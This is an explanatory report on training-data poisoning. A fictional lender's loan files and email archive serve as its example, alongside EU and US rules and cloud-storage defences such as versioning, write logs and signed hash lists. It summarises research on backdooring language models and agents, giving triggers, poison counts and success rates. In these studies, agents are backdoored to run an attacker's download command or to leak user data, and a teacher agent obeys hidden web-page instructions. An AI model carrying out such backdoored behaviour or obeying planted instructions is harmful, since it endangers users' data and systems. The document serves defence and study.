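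*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) studies evasion attacks, testing three kinds of model on altered applications from a large set of peer-to-peer loans. Training on similarly altered examples made the models much more resistant, mainly when the later attack was of the same type. The training records had not been poisoned, so the results don't measure protection against loan records planted in the training set.

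### What the law requires of lenders

The EU's AI Act classes systems that judge people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the technical measures must include ways to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training set, which the Act calls data poisoning. According to an explanatory passage of the Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers should also take account of the underlying computer infrastructure, which for the lender would include its storage buckets.

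These duties fall on the system's provider, which is the lender if the model was built in-house. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits an intruder better than a dishonest employee in collections. But the requirement about poisoned training sets does not specify an attacker, so a lender would be unwise to ignore insiders.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the start of the high-risk rules for credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. In *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin calls the postponement the most consequential of the changes.

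Systems already in use on the new date are also exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The amended article doesn't mention retraining, so if the lender puts its model into service in November 2027 and then retrains it every month with the same fields and settings, it could argue that the design hasn't changed. If that is right, the model could be trained on newly poisoned files for years without coming under the Act's rule on poisoning.

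Lenders must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it to evaluate creditworthiness, according to a commentary on the Act, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. This assessment concerns harm to applicants, so it would not necessarily uncover a backdoor that makes the system approve too many of them.

EU data protection law already requires European lenders to protect the integrity of borrowers' personal data. Banks are also subject to the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025 and covers the integrity of data in their computer systems. Adding false labels to a loan file breaches that integrity whether or not a model is later trained on the file.

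American bank regulators took a lighter approach in April 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, meaning the losses a bank can suffer by relying on a model's output. At the same time, the OCC withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The fictional lender would be far smaller, since its 100,000 loans of $9,000 total $0.9 billion.

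The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* does not mention data poisoning, but some of its recommendations would help against it. It recommends that banks assess the quality of the data behind a model, compare the model's predictions with actual outcomes, and apply the same principles to data they buy. Comparing predictions with outcomes could eventually expose the dental loans if the bank examined that group separately. According to a footnote, supervisory action is still possible when poor management of model risk leads to violations of law or unsafe practices.

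In the United States, many lenders that are not banks must follow the Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule, which requires them to log authorised users' activity and to have controls that detect tampering with customer information. The rule doesn't mention machine learning, but a lender that followed it would have a record of who added 63 dental loans to the files.

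## What poisoned text does to language models and agents

Anyone who doubts the label on a loan can compare it with the bank statements. A document has no such label. A language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, learns to predict each token of a text (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, so the text supplies its own right answers. For a document of T tokens, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

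where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If an attacker stores documents in which gibberish follows an odd phrase, producing gibberish after that phrase lowers the loss.

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns language and general knowledge from a corpus, a very large set of documents mostly from the web. Later stages use far less data. In fine-tuning, developers continue the training on examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions with good answers. They often then reward the model for answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check.

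Few companies pretrain a language model, but many store documents to fine-tune one. Suppose the fictional lender takes a finished model from another company and fine-tunes it on 20,000 customer emails and the staff's replies, so that it can draft answers. An intruder with write access to the lender's bucket can poison the fine-tuning data. The model may also arrive with a backdoor if someone poisoned the data it was pretrained on elsewhere.

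### 250 documents at every model size

Earlier experiments on pretraining assumed an attacker who controls a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%, which would mean planting 260 million tokens in a corpus of 260 billion. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that far less poisoned text is enough, and that the number of samples needed is nearly constant. They pretrained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts), on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for making good use of computing power. The largest model therefore trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

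They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in total.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This behaviour is not dangerous, but the researchers could measure it at any point in pretraining, whereas many harmful behaviours show up only after fine-tuning. They measured it by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. At every model size, the increase exceeded 200 with 250 poisoned documents, and the attack failed with 100.

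The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained a public model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on whether the training set held 1,000 or 100,000 examples. They fitted a formula to these results, with β for the number of poisoned examples and n for the size of the training set:

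$$\text{attack success rate} \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

By this formula, an attack success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data. In another test, they made GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model, switch to German after the trigger. That took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three training set sizes, from 1,000 to 100,000. The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. When training made larger adjustments at each step, 20 examples were enough instead of 90.

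In its account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The researchers also did not give the gibberish models the later training that commercial models receive. In a smaller test on the German backdoor, 100 corrective examples cut its success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero in a public model. However, the corrective examples were German questions with English answers, which a company could write only if it already knew what the backdoor did, as the researchers did.

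### A backdoor that runs commands

An agent is a language model whose output a program carries out as actions, so it can do more harm than a chatbot that produces gibberish. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned web text could make an agent run an attacker's command even if the developer did all later training on clean data.

Researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then trained each model as an agent that writes terminal commands, using three kinds of clean training: worked examples, pairs of better and worse answers, and practice on automatically scored tasks. The attack succeeded if the agent wrote a command to download a program from the attacker's server and run it.

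The researchers compared two triggers. One was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name, which an employee there might type in a normal request. The other was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to put where the agent would read it, such as in a web page or a support ticket. The table shows results measured after all the clean training and averaged over three training runs.

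| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary path: at least one hit in 32 attempts | Lowest and highest run | Ordinary path: share of single attempts | Rare string: at least one hit in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5% and 30.6% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4% and 83.5% | 10.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9% and 96.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% |

The headline figure of 92.7% is a generous measure of the attack's success because Hu and colleagues gave the agent each request 32 times and counted the request as a success if the command appeared at least once. They argue that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one hit. That is reasonable for an agent with thousands of users, but 50.9% is the relevant figure for an attacker who gets a single chance. Repetition also does not help equally with every request. If each request had a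 50.9% chance per attempt, practically all of them would produce a hit within 32 attempts, yet about 7% did not.

The gap between the two triggers may also come partly from how the researchers tested them. The ordinary paths appeared in requests to set up a machine, where downloading and running a program is a plausible next step. For the rare string, the researchers used unrelated tasks and excluded requests to download or install anything. They report no test of the poisoned models on setup requests with another company's path, so the kind of request may account for some of the 92.7%. It can't account for the whole figure, because models trained without poison never wrote the attacker's command.

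The clean training did little to remove the backdoor. In the 4-billion-parameter model on the ordinary path, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after the worked examples, 91.3% after the preference training and 92.7% at the end. It had averaged only 30.2% straight after pretraining, probably because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation. The 92.7% rate came from poisoned documents that presented the link between trigger and command as a fact. With documents that imitated conversations, the rate was only 3.2%.

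Tests without the trigger showed almost no sign of the poisoning. The finished agents never wrote the attacker's command on 300 ordinary terminal tasks, and wrote it in at most 0.06% of attempts on trigger-free versions of the rare-string tasks. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), this normal behaviour is why finished language models are so hard to scan for backdoors.

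The attack succeeded more often on larger models with both triggers, which is worrying because the largest commercial models have far more than 4 billion parameters. Nobody has published the same experiment at that scale. Every test also used the same command, and the researchers leave open whether an attacker could plant something more flexible, such as a tendency to add subtle security holes to code.

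### Poisoned recordings of agents at work

A developer can also fine-tune an agent on traces, which are recordings of what an earlier agent saw and did at each step of a task. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) poisoned these traces so that an agent trained on them would send a user's private details to an outside server whenever a trigger appeared.

In a simulated shop where agents handle customers' requests, the clean set had 4,000 examples. The backdoor never worked with 40 poisoned examples, worked in 1.0% of tasks with 80, and worked in 97.1% with 100. In a web-browsing test with 45,000 clean examples, the attack needed about 225 poisoned examples to have any effect, and 454 gave a success rate of 99.1%. The poisoned agents completed their ordinary tasks about as often as agents trained on clean data, and the four screening models tested on the recordings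 missed most of the poison.

Because the effect rises steeply between 80 and 100 examples, an owner can't judge the danger from a small trial. An owner who finds 80 poisoned recordings and trains a test agent on them might see almost no effect and conclude that they are harmless, even though another 20 in a different file would complete the attack.

Rare strings also made poor triggers here. When 5% of the web-browsing examples were poisoned, a trigger of natural words succeeded 98.2% of the time, while a random-looking string of similar length succeeded 8.4% of the time. Boisvert and colleagues suggest that random strings are harder to learn because they lack the patterns of ordinary language. In tables, by contrast, rare values usually made better triggers.

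Later training on up to 5,000 clean examples did not remove the backdoors, which still worked more than 90% of the time in the shop agents and every time in the browsing agents. The researchers had poisoned 50% and 25% of these models' training examples, much more than necessary, so a backdoor from lighter poisoning might have faded sooner.

An attacker doesn't always need access to the stored training set. Many developers let a strong "teacher" agent work on real websites and train a cheaper agent on recordings of what it did. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in a web page or in the output of a tool, and the teacher sometimes obeyed them. The developer's own program then saved recordings that contained both the trigger and the harmful action. In the shop test, 200 such recordings raised how often the cheaper agent obeyed the same instructions from 17% to 100%. In the browsing test,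 the rate rose from 41% to 92%.

The November 2026 warning from Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft about coding agents concerns this same later stage of training.

### Why the number needed varies so much

The count of 250 is not a constant of nature. The table sets it beside the results for agents.

| What the trigger sets off | Stage poisoned | Too few | Enough | Poisoning rate when enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
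| Gibberish | Pretraining | 100 documents | 250 documents | 0.00016% to 0.0035% |
| An attacker's command | Pretraining | 250 documents | About 500,000 documents | 0.1% |
| Leak of a shop customer's details | Fine-tuning | 40 examples | 100 examples | 2.5% |
| Leak of a web user's task | Fine-tuning | Fewer than 225 examples | 454 examples | 1% |

Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents in five runs, across all three model sizes, and the agent never wrote the attacker's command. The likely reasons are that writing a specific command is harder to learn than producing random text, and that the command also had to persist through three rounds of later training. Document length is a less likely reason. Their documents averaged about 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 in the gibberish study, but even 2,500 of them, with slightly more text in total than the 250 long ones, gave success rates of at most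 1.4%.

Their smaller runs do not settle whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters for such a backdoor. With the rare-string trigger, one 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8% with 50,000 poisoned documents in 40 billion tokens. Models of the same size averaged only 4.0% with 100 billion tokens, even though both the number of poisoned documents (ten times as many) and their share were higher. Neither number nor share explains that difference, but the 20.8% comes from a single run and may be due to chance.

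The evidence for a fixed count is therefore good for simple behaviours and weak for complex ones. Where the count is fixed, the result agrees with Manoj and Blum's proof that an attacker does not necessarily have to plant more records when there are more clean ones. In either case, a low poisoning rate does not show that a large corpus is safe. The rate in the command experiment was 0.1%, well below the rates in most of the experiments on tables.

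### Trying to outnumber the poison

When only a few examples are poisoned, the NSA and its partners advise adding clean data to make training more robust. The clean data is meant to "outnumber" the poisoned samples so that the model "forgets" them. They suggest, as one method, making slightly varied copies of existing records.

Adding genuine data counteracts distortion. In the lender's motorcycle group, the false labels left 280 recorded defaults in 2,000 loans, or 14%. If the lender adds another 2,000 genuine loans of the same kind, including 400 defaults, the rate rises to 680 in 4,000, or 17%, and the model refuses these applicants again. The new loans help because they come from the group under attack and are labeled correctly.

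Clean records seldom help in this way against a backdoor, because they don't contain the trigger. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text made no difference to the gibberish backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that clean data can even strengthen a backdoor.

In the main experiment, researchers told a model to answer everything in German and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. The model fine-tuned on the combined set answered in German for 72% of questions that mentioned Michael and for none of the others.

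Longer training does not explain the change. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German answers, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4%. With the training set fixed at 30,000 lists, the share of German answers peaked at 59% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and fell to zero when all were poisoned.

The effect also appeared in models that learned from visible content. Fine-tuning on 600 old-fashioned bird names for a user named Michael rarely made a model write like someone from the 19th century. Adding 20,000 modern bird names for other users made it do so in 72% of its answers to Michael. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, adding 9,000 clean pictures raised the backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5% on kinds of digit that the attacker had never poisoned. The effect was weaker in a test on harmful behaviour,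 where the share of misaligned answers under the trigger rose from 6.7% to 15.7%, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model.

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple explanation. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so training can link German to either one. It mostly links it to the task, and the effect disappears when someone asks about something else. The clean lists contain the same task without German, which leaves the name as the only thing that predicts it. Their formula for the strength L of the backdoor is

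$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q ranges from 0, when the clean examples are for an unrelated task, to 1, when they are for the same task. The constants a and c describe how hard it is to train the model to link German to the task and to the name. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 matching clean lists raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated text leaves it at 0.03.

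The formula also suggests how this result fits with the fixed count. With about 10,000 matching clean lists, L is already 0.69, and a million would raise it only to 0.77. Beyond 10,000, the clean data hardly matters and the number of poisoned examples is the limiting factor. Souly and colleagues may have run all their tests in that range. Their tests on refusals, for example, always included as many harmful questions without the trigger as with it, so the model always had examples to contrast with the poisoned ones. This is a conjecture, since Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned only small models and did no pretraining.

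Unrelated clean data mostly did not strengthen the backdoor. Replacing the clean lists with general instructions produced no German at all, although in the test on harmful behaviour one such set slightly raised the share of misaligned answers, to 9.7%. The backdoor also needed at least about 500 poisoned lists when there were 100,000 clean ones. Adding more clean data weakened the backdoor once the poison was so thin that a typical training step included none of it.

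The official advice is therefore sound for errors and distortion but unreliable for backdoors. Its recommendation to add varied copies of records is a particular concern, because copies of clean records are the kind of matching data that strengthened the backdoor in these experiments. If the lender copies its records before finding the poisoned ones, it will copy those too.

A different remedy is to train on clean data after the poisoned data, and its results are mixed. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples first and then fine-tuned on 100,000 clean ones, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. The agents in the shop and browsing tests kept their backdoors, but both tests used much heavier poisoning, and the shop test used less clean training.

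### What applies to a private corpus

The fine-tuning results are the most relevant to the lender's 20,000 emails. If an intruder added 100 false exchanges, those exchanges would make up about 0.5% of the training set. Whether that is enough depends on the model, the settings and the behaviour, but 100 is in the range that worked in several experiments. A larger archive would not necessarily make the lender safer. The lender's emails also resemble each other far more than web pages do, so the genuine exchanges would give the false ones the contrast that Clarke and colleagues found so effective.

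Because of that resemblance, if the lender suspects the July file and trains a test model on that file alone, it may see nothing, as the researchers did with their 5,000 lists. It would have to compare a model trained on the whole archive with one trained on the archive without the July file. Even then, it would find the poisoning only if someone tried the right trigger.

The order of the files matters too. When Souly and colleagues placed the poison at the end of fine-tuning, 100 or more examples worked very well, unless the training program made progressively smaller adjustments. A lender that trains on its emails in date order may therefore give the newest file more influence on the model. Poison spread evenly through the training set worked best, so shuffling would not solve the problem.

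The pretraining figures do not transfer directly, because the lender's bucket contains no pretraining corpus. Attackers also cannot reach the bucket through public routes such as expired web addresses and edits to Wikipedia. Anthropic argues that attackers are limited less by how many documents they can write than by whether they can get any into the training set. Getting documents into a private bucket is harder. But an intruder with write access can add 2,500 documents as easily as 250, so the number mainly affects the chance that somebody notices. The intruder can also delete genuine documents, which none of these experiments allowed.

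Customers write half of the lender's archive, so a fraudster without access to the bucket could send emails containing a trigger and wait for the lender to store them. However, staff write the replies, so the fraudster can't control them, just as a borrower can't control the label on an application. This protection disappears if the lender lets an agent answer emails and trains the next version on recordings of its work. Hidden instructions in a customer's email could then influence the reply as well, as the poisoned web pages did with the teacher agent.

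The lender also can't rely on training with its own emails to remove a backdoor that was already in the model. The attacker's command survived three rounds of clean training in the 4-billion-parameter model, and none of the lender's genuine emails would contain the trigger. A hidden command would do little damage if the lender only uses the model to draft letters for staff to read. But if the lender lets the model run programs or change loan records, a backdoor that someone planted in public web text years earlier could let an attacker reach the files that the lender's storage controls are meant to protect.

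## How to keep stored data from being changed unnoticed

An intruder who wants to relabel 120 motorcycle loans or add 63 dental loans has to write to the lender's bucket. The lender can give fewer people and programs write access, keep the original of every file, and check for changes before each training run.

### Fewer writers, for less time

Training requires only read access to the loan files. If the training program's identity can't replace them, an intruder who takes over that program can copy the borrowers' data but can't poison it. Google Cloud recommends separate identities for the stages of an automated pipeline, and regular audits of who can write to buckets that hold training data. A company can also attach conditions to a permission. The lender's upload program runs on the first of the month, so its write permission could apply only on that day. A thief who got the program's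 key on the fourteenth couldn't use it to write to the bucket until the first of the next month.

Separate identities don't limit what the upload program, or whoever corrects the files, can do with the write access they need.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a leaked credential can be used. The link that a Microsoft employee posted on GitHub would have worked until 2051, whereas a credential that expires after an hour is useless to someone who finds it in an old notebook. Google Cloud advises customers to keep the life of signed links as short as possible. For emergency accounts, which can do almost anything, it recommends granting permissions on request, for a limited time and a specific purpose. Expiry is less effective against an intruder who controls the computer that receives each new credential. An hour is also long enough to replace the July file, which takes only seconds once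 the false version is ready.

Blocking public access guards against an employee's mistake but doesn't stop someone with a valid key or signed link. Azure's container for serving websites stays public even when the owner has disabled anonymous access, according to Microsoft's October 2025 report. A company should never keep training files there.

### Why encryption does not stop an authorised writer

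Azure automatically encrypts everything in its storage service, and customers can't turn this off. Encryption at rest, or encryption of data on a disk, protects the data from someone who gets hold of the disk. But the service encrypts whatever a permitted writer uploads and decrypts it for anyone with permission to read it. If an intruder uses a stolen access key to upload a training file with false labels, the service encrypts the file as usual and decrypts it for the training program. Azure's optional second layer of encryption guards against a broken algorithm or a stolen encryption key, so it doesn't prevent this either.

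A company can also manage the encryption key itself. In Google Cloud, the storage service still uses that key on the company's behalf, so a person with write access to the bucket doesn't need to see it. The lender could halt a suspicious training run by disabling the key, which would make every file unreadable. An attacker who controlled the key could also disable it and demand a ransom. Google Cloud therefore recommends that different people manage the buckets and the keys.

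### Keeping the original

With object versioning, replacing a file creates a new version and keeps the old one. If an attacker replaces a lender's July file with a poisoned one, the true file stays in the bucket, so the lender can compare the two and restore the original. In Azure, nobody can edit an old version, and deleting one requires a more privileged role than writing does, according to Microsoft's *Blob versioning*.

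Versioning alone doesn't protect the next training run, because a program that requests the July file by name gets the current, poisoned version. Google Cloud recommends requesting a version by its unique number when a program depends on it. AWS's *Retaining multiple versions of objects with S3 Versioning* notes that any user with the right permission can suspend versioning. AWS charges for every version as a complete file, which costs little for tables of loans but more for large collections of video. Azure accounts set up for Data Lake Storage, a variant for large-scale data analysis, don't support versioning.

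Write-once retention stops users from deleting or overwriting a locked file before a set date. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes. In governance mode, users with a special permission can still delete a locked version, and AWS's web console overrides the lock for them by default, so they might delete a version without meaning to bypass the lock. In compliance mode, no user, including the root user, can delete a locked version before the set date without closing the AWS account.

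The lock applies to one version of a file, not to the file's name. Someone with write access can still upload a new July file under the same name, and a program that requests the file by name gets the new version. They can also send an ordinary delete request, in which case AWS reports success and places a marker on top of the locked version without removing it. A training program that reads all the current files would then no longer find the July file and might train without a month of loans.

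Microsoft offers a policy for whole containers, Azure's equivalent of buckets. In a container without versioning, the policy lets users create and read files but not change or delete them, so the July file stays as it was, under its own name. An intruder can still add a file, and because the lender's preparation program reads every file it finds, 63 dental loans in a new file would reach the training set. Administrators can shorten or remove the policy until they lock it, and Microsoft recommends locking it within about a day.

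Choosing how long to lock training data is awkward because the lender doesn't know how long it will use a model. AWS now lets a customer start the countdown when a later event occurs, so the lender could lock each file until a year after retiring the last model trained on that file. A lock also preserves mistakes already in the data. If someone poisoned the July file before it reached the bucket, the poisoned version stays there until the lock expires, and the lender has to direct the training program to a corrected one.

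### Write logs and a second person

A log of individual writes records who replaced which file and when. AWS does not keep one by default and charges extra for it, according to AWS's *Logging data events*. In Azure, an administrator has to choose which kinds of events to keep and where to store them. An answer on Microsoft's help site discusses a customer whose log showed reads and writes but no deletions. The lender should therefore test its logging, for instance by deleting a dummy file and checking that the deletion appears in the log.

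The log would record that the upload program replaced the July file at 11 p.m., but not which loans changed. It also prevents nothing unless someone reads it before the next training run. Google Cloud recommends sending logs to a separate, tightly controlled project so that an intruder in the loan bucket can't alter them. It also recommends setting an alert for changes to the access policy.

Microsoft sells a service that looks for suspicious access, such as a login from an unusual location, even if the customer keeps no logs. It can also scan new files for malware, which Microsoft recommends doing to prevent targeted poisoning. A malware scan would not find the false loan labels, because a label that reads "repaid" contains no malicious code.

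Requiring a second person to approve corrections restrains the engineer who is allowed to make them. The engineer puts the corrected July file in a waiting area, and a release program copies it to the training bucket only after a colleague has compared it with the old file and approved it. To change 120 labels, the engineer has to persuade or deceive the colleague. Deceiving them may be easy if the false changes are mixed in with 300 genuine corrections and the colleague checks none of them against the bank statements. The routine monthly upload would still go through without review unless the lender required approval for that too.

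### What the providers turn on by default

The table shows the settings that new customers start with.

| Control | AWS | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block on public access | On for new buckets | On for new accounts | Depends on the organisation's policy |
| Object versioning | Off | Off | Off, but replaced files stay recoverable for 7 days |
| Write-once retention | Off | Off | Off |
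| Log of individual writes | Off | Off | Off |

Cloud providers have done more about public access than about other risks to stored data. AWS's *Heads-Up* reports that the company restricted public access by default for all new buckets in April 2023. Microsoft made a similar change for new storage accounts, and Google Cloud automatically applies stricter storage policies to new organisations. Neither change covers existing accounts or organisations. A lender that set up its storage in 2021 therefore can't assume that it has any of these protections.

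Google Cloud's default 7-day period is short for a company that trains once a month, though customers can change it. If the lender keeps the default and an intruder replaces the July file on 3 August, the original is gone by 10 August, before the next training run on 1 September.

### A signed list of hashes

The lender can use hashes to check that the files used in training are the ones it stored, which none of the controls so far establishes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice it changes whenever the file does. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character hash from a file of any size. The chance that two different files have the same hash is about 1 in 10⁷⁷, and nobody knows a practical way to make a false file that matches a given hash.

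Suppose the lender's 100,000 loans are in 50 monthly files of 2,000 each. When the July file arrives, a separate program computes its hash before the file goes into the bucket. The program adds the file's name, version number and hash to a list, then signs the list with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this list.

The list would be little use without a signature, because an intruder who replaces the July file can easily compute its new hash and, if the list is an ordinary file in the same bucket, write that hash into the list. The lender therefore keeps the list and the secret key in a different cloud account, under an identity that can't write to the loan files. If the upload program held the secret key, anyone who took over that program could sign poisoned files.

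When training starts, the program continues only if

$$\operatorname{Verify}(k, L, s) = \text{true} \quad \text{and} \quad H(f_i) = h_i \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, 50$$

Here L is the list, s is its signature, and k is the public key. H is the hash function, f_i is a file as the training program received it, and h_i is the file's hash on the list. The program must also stop if it finds an unlisted file or if a listed file is missing. This catches an extra file of dental loans, and a July file hidden under a deletion marker.

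A signed list of file hashes still has a valid signature after a newer list replaces it. If a lender corrected 300 wrong labels in August, an intruder could restore the July list and the uncorrected files, and every hash would match. To prevent this, the lender can number its lists and have the training program reject any list with a lower number than the last one it used.

### Catching and locating one changed label

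On 14 August, an intruder with a leaked key changes the $9,000 used-car loan from "default" to "repaid" and uploads the July file under its old name. The new file still has 2,000 rows and is one character shorter than before. On 1 September, the training program computes the hashes and finds one that doesn't match. The table shows the first four characters of each hash.

| File | Hash on the signed list | Hash at training |
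|---|---|---|
| May | 83c1 | 83c1 |
| June | 1fd0 | 1fd0 |
| July | 4b7e | c952 |

The mismatch shows which file changed but not which loan, because changing one character produces a completely different hash, just as changing every row would. To find the loan, the lender can also keep a signed hash of each row, which takes up only 3.2 megabytes for 100,000 loans. For July, 1,999 row hashes match and one does not. The old version of the file shows that the label used to be "default", and the write log shows which identity changed it and when.

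Even without an old version, the lender could put "default" back into the row and see whether the hash matched. A thief who had the hash and knew the borrower's other details could do the same to learn whether that borrower had defaulted. The lender therefore has to protect the row hashes as carefully as the loan records.

Row hashes also help the colleague who approves corrections. If an engineer reports correcting 300 labels but 420 row hashes have changed, the colleague knows that 120 changes are unexplained.

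Harmless changes can also cause a mismatch. A program that sorts the rows or saves the file in another format changes the file's hash without changing any loan. If this happens often, staff may get used to overriding the check. To prevent this, the lender should compute the hashes from a fixed format and add every legitimate new version to the list.

### The gap between the check and training

Suppose the lender checks all 50 files at 8 p.m. and starts training at 2 a.m. An intruder replaces the July file at 11 p.m. and puts the original back at 6 a.m. Neither the evening check nor another the next morning would find anything wrong, but the model would have learned from the false file. Even with versioning and write logs off, the bucket would show that the July file was last uploaded at 6 a.m., and Google Cloud would by default keep the false file recoverable for 7 days. But the lender would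 have no reason to look further unless it noticed the odd upload time.

An intruder can change a file after a company checks it but before the company trains on it. The company can prevent this by checking the same copy that it trains on. The training program downloads each file to a disk that the intruder can't write to, checks the file's hash there, and trains from that disk. Requesting files by version number also helps, because a replacement file has a different number. If the training set is too large to download at once, the program can check each file as it reads it, but it has to repeat the check every time it reads the file again.

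If the lender's preparation program writes its results back to cloud storage, an intruder can alter them after the original files have passed every check, so the results need their own hashes. The training program also needs protection, because someone who can edit it can remove the hash check.

### The joint guidance of May 2025

NSA and its partners recommend most of these steps. They advise organisations to sign the original version of their data, and anyone who revises the data to sign the revision. An engineer who changes 120 labels would then have to sign the change in their own name. The agencies also want signatures that future quantum computers could not forge, but for a lender that retrains its model every month, keeping the signing key away from the upload program is more urgent.

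The guidance also recommends an append-only ledger, a signed record of changes to which users can add entries but from which they can't remove any. It serves as a record of provenance, meaning where data came from and who changed them. A common way to build one is to include the previous entry's hash in each new one:

$$h_t = H(h_{t-1} \,\|\, e_t)$$

Here e_t is entry number t, such as "engineer replaced July file, new hash c952", and the two bars mean that the program joins the two pieces of text before computing the hash. If someone rewrites entry 12, its hash changes, and so does the hash of every later entry.

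The agencies want to ensure that "no single entity can undetectably manipulate the data". A chain of hashes achieves this only if other people hold copies. An administrator who controlled the ledger and the signing key could rewrite entry 12, recompute all the later hashes and sign them again. The lender could guard against this by sending the latest hash to its outside auditor every month, since a rewritten chain would no longer produce that hash.

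The guidance calls for checking the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the organisation should abort the training and audit the whole database for changes. A certificate in the usual sense proves a system's identity, so the lender would still need hashes to check the contents. Aborting causes the lender little disruption, because it can keep using last month's model while it investigates. Relying on that model is a problem only if it was already poisoned.

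The agencies recommend storing each lasting change as a new entry, with a description of what changed. They acknowledge that an organisation may also need to delete material that is no longer relevant, which is difficult in an append-only database. A lender could have this problem if it had to erase a former borrower's details.

For image collections that consist of web addresses, the guidance advises curators to publish a hash of each picture, and developers to discard any download that doesn't match. This defeats an attacker who buys an expired domain and replaces the pictures, but it also discards some pictures that their owners changed innocently. Hashes don't help against someone who edits Wikipedia just before a snapshot, because the false edit is already in the text when the hash is computed. To prevent this, the agencies suggest taking the snapshot in random order, or freezing edits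 long enough for other editors to review them before release.

### What eight countries added in March 2026

In March 2026, agencies from Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US issued revised guidance on the suppliers of AI systems. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a summary of the changes, lists three main additions: revising risk management, testing the performance of models, and quarantining outside data until the organisation has tested it.

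*Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, published by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, explains how to quarantine outside data. An organisation stores the data on isolated systems, scans them automatically for malicious content and signs of poisoning, and moves them to its internal systems only after they pass. If the lender did this with the credit histories it buys, a bad delivery would not go straight into the training bucket. The quarantine protects the lender only as far as the scans can recognise poisoned records, which is a job for statistical screening.

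The guidance also tells organisations to require an AI bill of materials, a list of the components that went into a system. If a credit agency announced in October that someone had falsified its June data, the lender could use such a list to find every model trained on that data. The list would not reveal the falsification before the agency discovered it.

NCSC-NZ is more cautious about hashes and signatures than the 2025 guidance. It points out that they only verify that data matches the source and can't reveal changes made before publication. Tracking every change since a dataset's creation would give more protection, but the 2026 guidance describes methods for this as still in development.

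One of its case studies says that earlier joint reporting "confirmed" that attackers are already poisoning training data, and links to the 2025 guidance. The guidance calls poisoning through web data a viable threat and estimates what it would cost, but does not describe an actual attack.

### Four ways in, and what each control does

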